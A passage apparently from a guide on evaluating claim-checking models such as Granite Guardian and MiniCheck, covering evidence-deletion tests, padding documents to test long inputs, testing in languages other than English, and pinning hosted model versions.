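A second sign is that verdicts stay the same when the evidence is removed. The deletion test described earlier can detect this, using 50 accepted claims that each depend on a single passage. With those passages deleted, the permissive checker should accept about a third of the claims, as it does with other unsupported claims. If it still accepts most of them, it is relying on memory or on the wording of the claim.

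To test a checker on long documents, the developer can take short documents with known labels and add unrelated text before and after the relevant part. The correct labels don't change, so any drop in accuracy comes from the extra length. Some test claims should depend on the last paragraph, to make sure the software doesn't cut off the end of the document.

Checkers need separate tests in languages other than English, since Granite Guardian and MiniCheck were both trained on English data. A developer can have a person translate 100 or 200 labelled claims and their documents, then compare the acceptance and catch rates across languages. The best cut-off may differ between languages. In the study that tuned its judge on 540 items, the models that graded fluency were stricter than people, by an amount that varied with the language.

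Hosted models can also change without notice. The default setting in Jev's software doesn't fix a version, so Do Rosario and Atef specified one in every request. A developer should do the same, and rerun the labelled sample before moving to a new version.
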